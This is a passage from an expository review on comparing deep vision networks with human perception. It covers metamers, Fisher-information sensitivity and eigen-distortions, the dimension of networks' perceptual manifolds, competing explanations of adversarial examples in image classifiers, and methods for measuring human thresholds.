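In *Perceived face similarity reflects inverse-generative and naturalistic discriminative objectives*, Guo, Schütt and colleagues (2026) applied the same approach to similarity judgements. They compared six networks with the same basic design but different training. Two learned to identify people, two to reconstruct pictures of faces, one to name objects, and one to work out the shape, texture, pose and lighting behind a computer-generated face.

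Their search looked for whole sets of faces. It assumed in turn that each model was the correct account of human perception, and favoured sets for which a second copy of that model, trained from different random starting weights, predicted the first copy's judgements better than any other model did. Using two copies keeps the search from exploiting the quirks of a single one. In the experiment, 864 people arranged pairs of faces, six pairs at a time, by how different the two faces in each pair looked. Half of the people saw random pairs and half saw pairs chosen to make the models disagree.

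With random computer-generated faces seen from the front, no two models differed significantly in how well they predicted people's arrangements. With controversial faces of the same kind, four of the models did significantly better than the other two. Optimisation mattered less for photorealistic faces, because random pairs were varied enough to show that one model was best, a network trained to identify people from real photographs. No model was best for every kind of face. In the pooled results, the face-identification network tied with two others, one trained to recover shape and lighting and one trained to name objects. All six models fell well short of the agreement between people.

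The largest effect of this kind comes from a study of hearing. In the metamer experiments, a network's accuracy in predicting activity across the auditory cortex was unrelated to how recognisable its metamers were. Skrill, Feather and Norman-Haignere (2025), in *Universally Controversial Stimuli Reveal that Adversarial Robustness Improves DNN Prediction Accuracy*, offer a reason. They fitted an ordinary speech network and an adversarially trained version to brain scans of people listening to natural sounds. The two networks made almost the same predictions, so responses to those sounds could not have separated them. The researchers then synthesised sounds for which the predictions were uncorrelated, and scanned six new people. The robust network predicted responses to the new sounds slightly better than responses to natural ones, while the ordinary network's accuracy fell almost to zero.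 The experiment compared only one pair of networks, but it suggests that two networks can score alike on natural stimuli despite a very large difference between them.

### Sensitivity around a single image

These methods can change an image as much as necessary. Other methods test how a model responds to very small changes to one photograph, which relates more directly to what people can detect.

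Suppose that an image s produces a response r that varies a little from one presentation to the next, with probability density p(r|s). Let g be the gradient of log p(r|s) with respect to the pixels. The *Fisher information matrix* is the average of g times its own transpose over all possible responses:

I(s) = E[g gᵀ].

It measures how much the distribution of responses shifts when the image changes slightly. If the shift is large compared with the noise, an ideal observer who sees only the responses can detect the change.

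For an artificial network, which always gives the same response f(s) to the same image, researchers add imaginary noise. If the noise is Gaussian, independent for each unit and of variance 1, then

log p(r|s) = −½‖r − f(s)‖² + constant, so g = Jᵀ(r − f(s)).

Here J is the Jacobian, a table of how fast each unit's response changes with each pixel. The difference r − f(s) is just the noise, and the average of the noise times its own transpose is the identity matrix. This leaves

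I(s) = JᵀJ.

The *sensitivity* to a small change e is

d(e) = √(eᵀ I e),

which for this kind of model equals ‖Je‖, the length of the resulting change in the response. The predicted detection threshold in any direction is inversely proportional to the sensitivity in that direction.

In an example with two-pixel images, model A multiplies the first pixel by 10 and the second by 1, so its matrix is diag(100, 1), meaning 100 and 1 on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere. Model B multiplies them by 3 and 2, so its matrix is diag(9, 4). The threshold here is the length of change at which the sensitivity d(e) reaches 1.

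| Direction of change | Sensitivity of A | Threshold of A | Sensitivity of B | Threshold of B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| first pixel only, (1, 0) | 10 | 0.1 | 3 | 0.33 |
| second pixel only, (0, 1) | 1 | 1 | 2 | 0.5 |
| mostly the second, (0.18, 0.98) | 2.04 | 0.49 | 2.04 | 0.49 |

For each model, the just-detectable changes form an ellipse around the image. A's ellipse, 100e₁² + e₂² = 1, is long and thin, reaching 0.1 along the first pixel's axis and 1 along the second's. B's, 9e₁² + 4e₂² = 1, is rounder, reaching 0.33 and 0.5. The ellipses cross in the direction (0.18, 0.98), where both models predict the same threshold, so measuring a person's threshold there would not show which model is better.

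The useful directions are those where the ratio of the squared sensitivities,

(100e₁² + e₂²) / (9e₁² + 4e₂²),

is as large or as small as possible. It is largest for a change to the first pixel, at 100/9, and smallest for a change to the second, at 1/4. A is therefore about 3.3 times as sensitive as B to the first pixel and half as sensitive to the second. The real noise level in a person's visual system is unknown, so the models do not predict absolute thresholds, but they do predict a ratio. According to A, the threshold for the second pixel is 10 times the threshold for the first, and according to B it is 1.5 times.

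The matrix also connects metamers with adversarial examples. An eigenvector is a direction that the matrix stretches without turning, and its eigenvalue is the amount of stretching. A step of length 1 along an eigenvector with eigenvalue λ changes the response by √λ. If λ is zero, the direction is in the local null space, and small steps along it lead to metamers of the model. If λ is very large, a tiny step changes the response a great deal. An adversarial attack needs such a change, but it must also push the response across a category boundary.

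Either kind of direction counts as a fault only by comparison with human perception. If a person responded to images as model B does, A would be too sensitive to the first pixel, which is the adversarial failure, and not sensitive enough to the second, which is the metamer failure. The ratio of the model's sensitivity to the person's is high in the adversarial failure and low in the metamer failure.

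### The most and least visible distortions

Measuring a person's complete matrix is impractical. In *Comparing neural models using their perceptual discriminability predictions*, Zhou, Chun and colleagues estimate that it would require about 300,000 thresholds, even for an image of 100 by 100 pixels and with a generous assumption about how simple human sensitivity is. At two minutes per threshold, that is 10,000 hours per person.

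In *Eigen-Distortions of Hierarchical Representations*, Berardino, Ballé and colleagues (2017) measured only two directions for each model and photograph, the eigenvectors with the largest and smallest eigenvalues. If the model is right, these *eigen-distortions* should be the easiest and hardest changes to see. The matrix is too big to store, but a program can find its leading eigenvector by repeatedly multiplying random noise by the matrix and rescaling the result. For model A, (1, 1) becomes (100, 1), which rescales to (1, 0.01). The next round gives (1, 0.0001), and the result is soon almost exactly (1, 0). Subtracting the largest eigenvalue from each diagonal entry of the matrix and repeating the process gives the eigenvector with the smallest eigenvalue.

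Observers saw a photograph and a distorted version for one second each and said which looked more distorted. The researchers adjusted the strength of the distortion to find the threshold at which people were right 75% of the time. They scored each model by dividing people's threshold for the distortion it predicted would be hardest to see by their threshold for the one it predicted would be easiest. The score would be highest for a model whose hardest and easiest distortions were the same as people's.

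The first test used ten observers and VGG16, a network trained to classify objects. The network's early layers predicted human sensitivity to distortions better than its deeper layers did. The distortions that a layer predicted would be easiest to see became more visible to people with depth, but the ones it predicted would be hardest to see generally did too.

Then 19 observers tested models that the researchers had trained to predict human ratings of image quality. Three of them did about equally well on ratings they had not seen in training:

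- a four-layer convolutional network with 436,908 parameters (correlation 0.86);
- a weighted combination of VGG16's layers (0.84);
- a model of early vision with 12 parameters (0.82), which includes *gain control*, the scaling of each response by the brightness and contrast nearby.

Their eigen-distortions were very different, and the model of early vision clearly predicted people's thresholds best. Even a simplified version of it, whose correlation with the ratings was only 0.74, predicted them better than both larger models did. The convolutional network did somewhat worse than the early layers of VGG16, which had no training on quality ratings. Fitting human judgements of a fixed set of distortions evidently did not give the larger models humanlike sensitivity to other distortions.

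The theory is exact only for infinitely small changes. A distortion may have to be large before anyone notices it, and at that size the matrix may no longer describe the model well.

### Comparing models directly

Eigen-distortions can miss a difference between two models. For a three-pixel image, models with the matrices diag(100, 25, 1) and diag(100, 4, 1) have the same most and least visible distortions and predict the same thresholds for them. The models differ only in their sensitivity to the middle pixel, which is 2.5 times as high in the first model.

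Zhou and colleagues look for the directions in which the ratio of two models' sensitivities is greatest and smallest, as in the two-pixel case. They call these *generalised eigen-distortions*. A person sees the original photograph and two versions, one altered in each direction, and says which alteration is more noticeable. In principle, one answer per photograph is enough to compare the models.

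The sizes of the two changes matter, however. Models A and B both predict that a change to the first pixel is easier to see than an equal change to the second. Zhou and colleagues' rule, which compares a person's thresholds in the two directions, would choose A even for a person whose thresholds were exactly B's. Changing the first pixel by 0.25 and the second by 1 solves the problem. A's responses are then 2.5 and 1, while B's are 0.75 and 2, so the models disagree about which change is easier to see.

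Their experiment with people avoids this weakness. It compared two small networks that had learned to reconstruct handwritten digits, one with a penalty that encourages sparse weights and the other with a penalty that encourages smooth weights. Each alteration lay in one network's null space, so that network predicted it would be invisible while the other predicted it would be visible. For 200 digits, two participants' answers favoured the sparse network 78% and 80% of the time. The agreement is encouraging, but two people judging simple digits is a weak test. For colour vision, Zhou and colleagues compared two models against thresholds measured in the 1940s and did not test anyone new.

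With many models, even the pairwise method requires a lot of distortions. Feather, Lipshutz and colleagues (2024), in *Discriminating Image Representations with Principal Distortions*, use a single pair for all the models. For two distortions u and v, log(d(u)/d(v)) measures how much more sensitive a model is to u than to v. The *principal distortions* are the pair for which this value varies most across the models. For changes to the first and second pixels, A's value is log 10, or 2.3, and B's is log 1.5, or 0.4. A person whose thresholds differed by a factor of 3 would have a value of 1.1, closer to B's. Experimenters could discard the models farthest from people, find a new pair for the rest, and repeat.

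| Method | Distortions per photograph for four models | Tests on people |
|---|---|---|
| Eigen-distortions | 8 | 10 observers in one experiment, 19 in another |
| Generalised eigen-distortions | 12 | two participants, handwritten digits |
| Principal distortions | 2 | none |

Feather, Lipshutz and colleagues judged the results by eye. For the model of early vision and each of three simpler versions, they scaled the two distortions so that the model was equally sensitive to both. If that model were right, both distortions should be about equally visible to people. Their inspection favoured the full model and the simplest one, which has no gain control. But in the 2017 experiment, people's thresholds had ranked the simplest version last of the four, so inspection by a few researchers may not be a reliable substitute for measurement.

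They also applied the method to object-recognition networks. AlexNet was more sensitive to changes in the textured parts of a photograph, and ResNet50 to changes in smooth areas such as sky. Training on Stylized ImageNet, which makes networks rely less on texture, did not remove this difference. Adversarial training had a much larger effect. Ordinary networks of both designs were more sensitive to unstructured noise, while most layers of the adversarially trained ones were more sensitive to smooth changes of colour and to shading around edges. Adversarial training had also helped in the metamer experiments, where Stylized ImageNet had not. Nobody has yet measured how visible these principal distortions are to people.

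## Why do networks accept so many images that people would reject?

Noise-like metamers, and meaningless patterns that a network classifies as a bagel, show that a network's category can contain pictures that no person would put there. They don't show how much of image space such pictures take up. Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026) tried to estimate this in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*. They argue that adversarial examples exist because these categories are too large.

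### Sampling a network's category

Salvatore and colleagues define a network's *perceptual manifold* for a class as the set of all images that the network assigns to that class with a probability above 0.9. Most of their networks were trained on CIFAR-10, whose 32-by-32-pixel images each contain 3,072 colour values, scaled here from 0 to 1.

Nobody can list every image in such a set, so the researchers sampled it. Each search started from random pixel values and adjusted them, keeping each between 0 and 1, until the network's probability for a class such as "cat" passed 0.9. The researchers collected about a million images per class and estimated the dimension of each collection in two ways.

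The *participation ratio* counts the directions in which the images vary substantially. If λ1, λ2 and so on are the variances along the collection's principal axes, it equals

(λ1 + λ2 + …)² / (λ1² + λ2² + …).

Variances of 4, 4 and 0 give 8²/32 = 2. Variances of 9, 1 and 0 give 10²/82 = 1.2, because nearly all the variation is in one direction.

The *two nearest neighbours* method estimates the dimension of the surface that a collection of images lies on. It compares the distance from each image to its nearest neighbour with the distance to its second nearest. When points are scattered over a d-dimensional surface, a share 1/m^d of them have a second neighbour more than m times as far away as the first. Half of the points on a line have a second neighbour more than twice as far away, but only about one in a thousand do on a 10-dimensional surface. The method underestimates high dimensions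 unless the collection is enormous, so its estimates for networks are lower limits.

| Collection of images | Pixel values per image | Participation ratio | Two nearest neighbours |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 photographs of one class | 3,072 | about 10 | about 20 |
| Ordinary network, one class | 3,072 | about 3,000 | at least 500 |
| Most robust networks, one class | 3,072 | about 250 | at least 150 |
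| CLIP, small images | 3,072 | about 2,650 | at least 410 |
| Photographs of one kind of scene | 150,528 | about 20 | about 45 |
| CLIP, full-size images | 150,528 | over 135,000 | at least 3,450 |

The images from the ordinary network vary in almost every direction that the pixel space allows, and they look like noise. Those from the most robust networks are much closer to the photographs, but their participation ratio is still about 25 times that of the photographs.

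CLIP has no fixed list of classes. It turns pictures and captions into lists of numbers and scores how closely two lists point in the same direction, with 1 for a perfect match. The researchers therefore searched for images that scored at least 0.6 with a caption such as "a photo of a bedroom". As a control, they used a caption of random letters. The set of images found for this caption had the same dimension as the sets for real captions, and all of its images looked like noise. The high dimension therefore seems to be a general property of the part of CLIP that processes images, and isn't evidence of how CLIP represents bedrooms. A search can steer that part from noise towards either a meaningful or a meaningless caption.

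The threshold of 0.6 also makes this an odd definition of a category, because it excludes typical photographs of bedrooms from CLIP's "bedroom" set. Ordinary photographs typically score only about 0.3 with a vague but accurate caption, and white noise scores about 0.25.

### From dimension to distance

To connect dimension with adversarial examples, Salvatore and colleagues replace the perceptual manifold with a filled ellipsoid. It has d dimensions, sits at a random position in a space of D dimensions, and has principal radii r1 to rd. They estimate the average squared distance from a random image to the ellipsoid as

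(D − d)/6 + (√(d/6) − R)²,

where R is the effective radius, the square root of the average squared radius. The second term counts as zero when R is larger than √(d/6).

The sixths are the average squared difference between two random pixel values from 0 to 1. Two random CIFAR-sized images are therefore 3,072/6 = 512 apart in squared distance on average, or about 22.6 in ordinary distance. The first term covers the directions in which the ellipsoid has no extent. The second covers the ellipsoid's own directions, where a random image is typically √(d/6) from the centre and only the part of that distance outside the ellipsoid counts.

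The researchers drew the radii evenly from 6 to 30, which makes R about 19.3. For an ellipsoid of 20 dimensions, the first term is 3,052/6, or about 509, and the second is zero because √(20/6) is about 1.8, which is less than R. The ellipsoid is therefore almost as far away as another random image. For an ellipsoid of 3,072 dimensions, the first term is zero and the second is (22.6 − 19.3)², or about 11.

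Salvatore and colleagues give about 50 for the full-dimensional case, not 11. Their figure is close to correct for these ellipsoids, since calculating the nearest point directly gives about 52. The formula's result is too low because it treats the ellipsoid as a sphere of radius R. For example, an ellipse that reaches 1 unit from its centre horizontally and 7 vertically has an R of 5. The point (3, 3) is 4.2 units from the centre, so the formula counts it as inside, but it is about 2 units outside the ellipse on its narrow side.

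With either figure, distance falls steeply as dimension rises. But even a squared distance of 50 is a distance of about 7, whereas changing every value of a CIFAR picture by the usual budget of 8 levels out of 255 moves it by only 1.7. The ellipsoid model therefore explains the direction of the effect but does not by itself predict adversarial examples within that budget.

A category must extend a long way in most directions to be close to everything, so high dimension alone is not enough. A full-dimensional ball with a radius of 1 would be at a squared distance of (22.6 − 1)², or about 468, nearly as far as the 20-dimensional ellipsoid.

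In real networks, the squared distance from the starting noise to the image where the search stopped was close to zero for the highest-dimensional manifolds and about 600 for the lowest-dimensional ones. These are upper limits on the distance to the manifold, because the search may not find the nearest image. The distances were slightly shorter when the search started from photographs of other classes.

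### Are the human and machine figures comparable?

The human figure of 10 to 20 comes from measuring photographs, without testing any people. An accurate network also classifies most of those photographs correctly, so the photographs it accepts would score about 10 as well. So the comparison is between everything a search can get a network to accept and a sample of what people normally photograph.

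People recognise cats in drawings, silhouettes and grainy pictures, none of which are in the sample. They also accept a photograph with noise too faint to see. This tolerance of noise alone makes the human category 3,072-dimensional in the strict sense, because every pixel value can vary a little independently of the others. The same is true of any network whose probabilities change smoothly, because an image with a probability of 0.95 can move slightly in any direction and stay above 0.9. A network that resists small changes in every direction must also have full-dimensional categories. "Dimension" is therefore a useful measure here only if it means the number of directions in which a category extends far.

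The participation ratio is roughly the number of directions along which images vary substantially. If photographs vary along 20 directions with a variance of 10 in each, adding noise with a variance of 0.0001 to all 3,072 values leaves the ratio at about 20. Drawings and heavy grain would raise the ratio, but nobody knows by how much.

Gaziv and colleagues' experiments suggest that human categories extend well beyond the photographs. If each category were a 20-dimensional ellipsoid at a random position, the nearest member of another category would be almost as far away as a random picture. Yet people usually chose the target category after an image was changed by less than a quarter of the typical distance between two photographs. The comparison is loose because real categories are not at random positions, but people evidently accept many images that lie much closer to other categories than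 ordinary photographs do.

The figures for networks depend on the starting point of the search. A million images of pure noise, with no search at all, would have a participation ratio of about 3,063, or about 131,000 if the images were ImageNet-sized. Salvatore and colleagues report just over 130,000 for an ordinary ResNet50. If a network needs only a tiny change to classify noise as a cat, the final images are still essentially noise and their participation ratio is almost unchanged, so the ratio and the distance travelled are not independent measurements. The result still means that the network accepts something close to almost any noise image, but a search that started from plain-coloured pictures could produce a very different number.

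A high participation ratio also does not show that a category has a large volume. The four corners of a square have a participation ratio of 2, the same as a filled square, although four points have no area. A network's category could similarly consist of thin threads that pass close to every image but occupy very little of the space. The claim that networks accept "exponentially many" images that people reject depends on volume, which the researchers did not measure. The weaker claim, that networks confidently accept a great many images in which people see nothing, holds because the samples look like noise.

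### Does high dimension cause the vulnerability?

Salvatore and colleagues compared 18 CIFAR-10 networks that varied widely in robustness. The more robust networks had lower-dimensional perceptual manifolds, which lay farther from random images. Nobody had trained these networks to reduce the dimension. ImageNet networks showed the same pattern.

These are correlations, and adversarial training could produce both results without one causing the other. In a network that resists small changes, a search that starts from noise has to change the image more, and the images it produces keep less of the noise. The method may also contribute. On ImageNet, robust networks typically give correct answers a probability of only 60% to 70%, while ordinary networks often exceed 85%, so reaching the same fixed threshold takes a more extreme image in a robust network. The researchers also had to add noise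 or momentum to some searches, mostly for the more robust networks.

A better test would be to train a network directly to have lower-dimensional categories, without showing it any adversarial examples. If the network became robust, that would be good evidence that lower dimension causes robustness.

An earlier study with two of the same researchers, *What does a deep neural network confidently perceive?* (Fort, Cubuk and colleagues, 2022), found the opposite relationship. It measured a category's dimension by taking random slices through the 3,072-dimensional space of images. A random line in a three-dimensional room will usually hit a large flat sheet but miss a thin wire, because the dimensions of the line and the sheet add up to three. In the same way, if a search within a random 50-dimensional slice can usually find an image that the network confidently classifies as a cat, the cat category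 has an effective dimension of about 3,072 − 50 = 3,022.

By this measure, an ordinary CIFAR-10 network's categories had more than 3,000 dimensions, which agrees with the later result. But among the networks compared, those with higher-dimensional categories were more robust to random noise and other common distortions. Categories were also higher-dimensional in wider networks and in networks trained on more data, and lower-dimensional in networks trained on randomly shuffled labels.

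The two findings can both be true, since one concerns random distortions and the other adversarial ones, and the slices measure dimension differently. Still, together they show that better vision does not always go with lower dimension. In one exception to their own trend, Fort and colleagues found that averaging the predictions of several networks improved accuracy and reduced the dimension, apparently because an image has to lie in the categories of several networks at once. That fits the evidence from metamers that much of what a network accepts is specific to that network.

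### Features that people do not use

Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) offer the best-known rival explanation in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*. They argue that photographs contain faint patterns that predict the category well, and that networks use these patterns because training rewards only accuracy.

Suppose an image consists of two numbers. The first is 1 or −1, and its sign correctly distinguishes cats from dogs 90% of the time. The second is only 0.01 or −0.01, but its sign is correct 99% of the time. A network trained for accuracy will rely on the second. An attacker who can change each number by 0.02 can reverse the network's answer on every image. A person who sees only the first number is still right 90% of the time.

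A feature f is a function of the image x, and the label y is 1 or −1. The feature is *useful* if the average of y·f(x) is above zero, and *robustly useful* if the average stays above zero after an attacker makes the worst permitted change to every image. In the example, both numbers are useful but only the first is robustly useful.

To test whether such features exist, Ilyas and colleagues changed each training picture slightly so that an ordinary network assigned it to a new class, then relabelled it with that class. The resulting pictures look mislabelled to a person. For example, a picture of a dog might be labelled "cat". The researchers trained a new network on these pictures alone and tested it on unaltered photographs with correct labels.

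| Training pictures | CIFAR-10 accuracy | Accuracy on part of ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| original photographs and labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| perturbed towards a random class and relabelled | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| perturbed towards a fixed wrong class and relabelled | 43.7% | 64.4% |

In the last row, every dog might be labeled "cat" and every cat "ship", so a network that relied on what is visible in the pictures would learn the wrong labels. The network still did far better on CIFAR-10 than the 10% expected from guessing. The perturbations must therefore have contained patterns that also occur in real photographs of the new class.

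Another of their experiments used model metamers, though not under that name. They made a metamer of each training photograph at a network's second-to-last layer, starting from an unrelated picture, and trained new networks on these images in the ordinary way. When the metamers came from an adversarially trained network, the new networks were accurate and fairly robust. When they came from an ordinary network, they tended to look like the unrelated starting pictures, yet the new networks were still accurate, with almost no robustness. An ordinary network's metamers can thus carry information about the original category that people cannot see.

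This explanation also accounts for much of what Salvatore and colleagues observed. If a network classifies images by faint patterns, it will label noise as a cat when the noise contains the faint patterns of a cat. Salvatore and colleagues object that faint features alone don't explain why the whole category shrinks in robust networks. But a network that assigns high confidence only to images with visible shapes would also reject most noise, so the two accounts may describe the same change in different terms.

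On this view, people resist adversarial examples because they do not use the faint features, so perturbations made to fool an ordinary network should mean little to them. *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* (2020), a philosophical paper, suggests that human eyesight may not be sharp enough to detect these features, or that people may not be able to take in fine patterns spread across a whole image. The view also predicts that robust networks are better guides to human vision, and most of the experiments with metamers and large perturbations have found this.

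Ordinary perturbations bias people's choices by a few percentage points, which is harder to explain if the features are completely invisible to people. *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021) argues that some fragile features respond to small patterns that look meaningless alone but are tied to meaningful ones, such as a fragment of a larger shape. If so, people might respond weakly to the fragment too.

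Ilyas and colleagues don't claim to explain every adversarial example. They cite Preetum Nakkiran, who made adversarial examples from which a new network could learn nothing useful about real photographs.

### Many small changes that add up

An older explanation needs no assumption about what photographs contain. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) attributes adversarial examples to the nearly linear way networks respond to small changes. If a unit computes a weighted sum of n pixel values, with weights of average size m, then changing every value by ε in the most effective direction changes the sum by εmn, which grows with n.

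"Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples" showed that even a linear classifier can be fooled by adversarial changes to an image. One that told handwritten 3s from 7s with an error rate of 1.6% got 99% wrong after such changes of 0.25 to each pixel value, on a scale from 0 to 1. A linear classifier also accepts far too many images, because its boundary is flat and every image on one side counts as a 3, however little it resembles a digit.

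Deep networks are less linear than this explanation assumes. The most common designs are made up of many linear pieces, and *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) counted the pieces along straight lines through image space. A line in the direction of an attack crossed more pieces than a line in a random direction. This contradicts the strict version of the explanation, which predicts that a photograph and its adversarial version lie on the same piece. But a function can change slope often and still keep rising, so small effects could still add up in a network that is not linear.

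The explanation predicts that any visual system, including a person's, will be vulnerable if it adds up many inputs almost linearly. Human resistance would then have to come from strong nonlinearity, and Goodfellow and colleagues did find that some strongly nonlinear models were less vulnerable. But the explanation gives no particular reason for people to lean towards the *same* wrong answer as a network. The perturbation that made the linear classifier mistake 3s for 7s did not look to people like anything related to either digit.

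### Is some error unavoidable?

A third group of explanations treats adversarial examples as a consequence of geometry for any classifier. Gilmer, Metz and colleagues (2018), in *The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples*, developed the idea with artificial data on two spheres, one inside the other. Shafahi, Huang and colleagues (2018), in *Are adversarial examples inevitable?*, proved a result for images. Take a class to which the classifier assigns at most half of all possible images. A random member of that class is either misclassified or within an L2 distance ε of an image with a different label, with a probability of at least

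1 − U·e^(−πε²)/(2πε).

This is the corrected form of the bound that Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues (2026) gave in *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control*. U measures how concentrated the class is, and equals 1 if its members are spread evenly over all possible images. In that case, a distance of 1 is enough for at least 99.3% of images, whatever the classifier.

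Real photographs are far from evenly spread. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues took photographs of vegetable seeds, added flipped, cropped and otherwise altered copies, and calculated the volume of a box just large enough to hold each class. At 32 by 32 pixels, the average volume was about e^(−0.8 × 3,072), or e^(−2,458), of the whole space. U is then at least e^(2,458), so the bound guarantees nothing until ε reaches about 28, which is more than the typical distance between two random images. The classes were even more concentrated at higher resolutions.

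Shafahi and colleagues concluded that the distribution of the data matters more than the number of dimensions. *Empirically Measuring Concentration* (2019) estimated the effect on real image collections and found that it could not be the only reason for networks' errors.

Resolution seems to matter in practice. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues trained 192 networks on pictures from 64 to 400 pixels wide and found that larger pictures needed a smaller average change to each pixel value to fool the networks. For a classifier built on CLIP and trained on the seed photographs, the mean squared change needed to fool it on 90% of pictures fell tenfold, from 1.74 millionths to 0.17 millionths. But the largest pictures have 39 times as many values as the smallest, so the L2 length of the change rose from about 0.15 to 0.29. Whether larger pictures are easier to attack therefore depends on the measure.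 The researchers leave open whether the cause is geometry, the data or the design of the networks.

If no classifier could avoid adversarial examples, some small change to almost any picture would fool people too. *Adversarial examples from computational constraints* (2018) therefore treats human robustness as evidence that robust classifiers can exist. But experiments have shown only that people resist the small perturbations that can be found using networks.

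### Robust networks and recognisable samples

Salvatore and colleagues also looked at individual images from the perceptual manifolds. One network had a robust accuracy of 43%, meaning that it still classified 43% of test pictures correctly under attack. Its images all looked like noise, and their participation ratios were between 1,397 and 3,016. In a network with a robust accuracy of 60%, the dog and horse images were recognisable and had ratios of about 300. In one with 71%, people could make out a horse, a dog and a deer, with ratios of 140, 133 and 80.

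This study and that of Feather and colleagues agree on the largest difference, which is between ordinary networks and the most robust ones. They seem to conflict over adversarially trained networks, because Feather and colleagues found that robustness among these did not significantly predict how well people recognised the metamers. But the studies tested different images. Unlike a metamer, a sample from the perceptual manifold only has to make the network confident of a class. A network could keep enough detail for recognisable metamers and still base its final answer on features that can also be present in noise.

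The new evidence is also much more limited. The researchers judged the samples by eye and found recognisable ones in only a few classes of the most robust networks. They link recognisability to the dimension of each class. Even if they are right, a network's overall robustness could be a poor predictor of recognisability, because dimension varies a good deal between classes in the same network.

Even if a category shrank to 20 dimensions, it could still contain the wrong images. In even the most robust networks, the main directions in which the samples varied were hardly closer to those of real photographs than expected by chance. To test whether dimension predicts human recognition better than robustness does, researchers could show people samples from all 18 networks and ask them to name the class.

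## Why is it hard to map what people treat as the same?

Researchers can find out what a network classifies as a cat by running a search on the network itself. They cannot do this with a person, as Feather and colleagues point out, because they have no access to the brain's parameters and responses. Instead, they can compute images on a network that stands in for the person, or change images by trial and error based on the person's answers.

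### Attacks through a stand-in

A *white-box* attack uses the target's own weights. Attacks on people have to use stand-ins, which are much less similar to people than two networks with the same design and training are to each other.

For a small perturbation along the stand-in's most sensitive direction, the change in the person's response is roughly

ε × S × c.

Here ε is the length of the perturbation, and S is the person's response to a change of length 1 in their own most sensitive direction. The cosine of the angle between that direction and the perturbation is c, which is 1 if they coincide and 0 if they are at right angles. The experiment measures only the product of S and c, so a response of 0.5 to a perturbation of length 1 could mean that the person is fairly insensitive and the stand-in is perfect (S = 0.5, c = 1), or that the person is ten times as sensitive and the stand-in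 is poor (S = 5, c = 0.1).

A failed attack is weak evidence that people are robust, while a successful one sets a lower bound on their sensitivity. In Gaziv and colleagues' experiment, people's apparent sensitivity depended heavily on which network guided the attack. People began to choose the target more than 10% of the time at a length of about 9 with the network trained on a budget of 3, and at about 11 with the one trained on a budget of 10. With the ordinary network, they did not pass 10% at any length up to 30, so an experiment using only that network would have suggested that people were stable over the whole range.

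Researchers can check a stand-in model by improving it and seeing whether the measured sensitivity rises. It did when Guo and colleagues retrained their model of a monkey's neurons each day, with about 20,000 responses to learn from by the second day and 100,000 by the sixth. If they had stopped on the second day, they would have underestimated the neurons' sensitivity to the smallest perturbations by a factor of at least 2.7.

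Random perturbations don't need a stand-in, but they barely move a picture along any particular direction. For a 224 by 224 colour picture, the cosine between a random perturbation and a given direction is typically about 1/388. A perturbation of the same size from a stand-in with a cosine of only 0.1 moves the picture about 39 times as far along that direction. Guo and colleagues found that random noise and blending towards another photograph both changed the neurons' responses much less than perturbations from the fitted model did.

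Model metamers have a different limitation. A search on a network can only produce changes that leave the network's response the same, so it cannot find changes that people ignore but that alter the network's response.

Reznik and colleagues found with four robust networks that direct access to the target can greatly change the result. Each network matched people's answers only about half the time on images that targeted it, but 64.6% to 72.0% of the time on images that targeted the other three. None of the images targeted a particular person. Reznik and colleagues cite Nikolaus Kriegeskorte's suggestion that each person may have individual adversarial weaknesses, which stay hidden because experimenters cannot target an individual.

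### Too many directions to test

Trial and error needs no model of the person, but it is slow. In the experiment described below, people did 90 trials in 9 to 12 minutes, and each threshold took 25 trials. At that rate, measuring a threshold in each of 150,528 independent directions around one photograph would take about 3.8 million trials, or 6,300 to 8,400 hours.

Even that would not be enough, because thresholds along the axes do not determine thresholds between them. Take an image with two pixels and two people whose sensitivity matrices are

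[1, 0; 0, 1] and [1, 0.9; 0.9, 1],

with a semicolon separating the rows. Both people have a threshold of 1 for a change to either pixel alone. If one pixel gets brighter while the other gets darker by the same amount, the first person's threshold is still 1. The second person's squared sensitivity is 1 − 0.9 = 0.1, so their threshold is 1/√0.1, or about 3.2. Testing the pixels separately would miss the direction to which the second person is nearly blind.

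Colour vision has few dimensions, but mapping it still takes thousands of trials. *Comprehensive characterization of human color discrimination thresholds* (Hong, Bouhassira and colleagues, 2026) measured how well eight people could distinguish colours of equal luminance. These colours form a plane, so a complete map has four dimensions, two for the reference colour and two for the comparison colour. On each trial, participants picked the odd one out of three coloured blobs.

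A program chose 6,000 trials for each person. It spread the first 900 evenly over the plane and placed most of the rest where they were expected to give the most information about the thresholds. The researchers then fitted a model, assuming that the noise in a person's colour vision changes smoothly from one colour to the next. The fitted model predicts performance for any pair of colours in the plane. To check it, they measured 25 thresholds directly in each person, using another 240 trials per threshold. This conventional method took 6,000 trials to measure 25 thresholds, as many trials as it took to map the whole plane with the model.

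With ten levels on each axis, a plane of colours contains 10⁴ pairs, or 10⁶ if luminance also varies. Colour pictures of 224 by 224 pixels form 10³⁰¹⁰⁵⁶ pairs. Assuming that results vary smoothly between similar images helps less with photographs than with single colours, because photographs are typically much farther apart than the smallest changes people can detect. Results from around one photograph may therefore be of little use in predicting results around another.

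### Adjusting images to a person's answers

*MAME* (multidimensional adaptive metamer exploration; Kamao, Ono and colleagues, 2026) combines the two approaches. A network supplies a few directions in which to change a picture, and the person's answers determine how far to go. For the network, the researchers chose a ResNet50 adversarially trained with an L2 budget of 3, because earlier work had found its metamers relatively close to human ones.

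The directions come from Gram matrices, which summarise texture. Each entry in the matrix is for a pair of filters in a layer, and is found by multiplying their activations at each position and adding up the products. Suppose one filter's activations at three positions are (1, 2, 0) and another's are (0, 1, 3). The entry for the pair is 0 + 2 + 0 = 2, and the entries for each filter with itself are 5 and 10. Rearranging the positions to give (2, 0, 1) and (1, 3, 0) leaves all three entries unchanged. The matrix therefore records which features occur together but not where.

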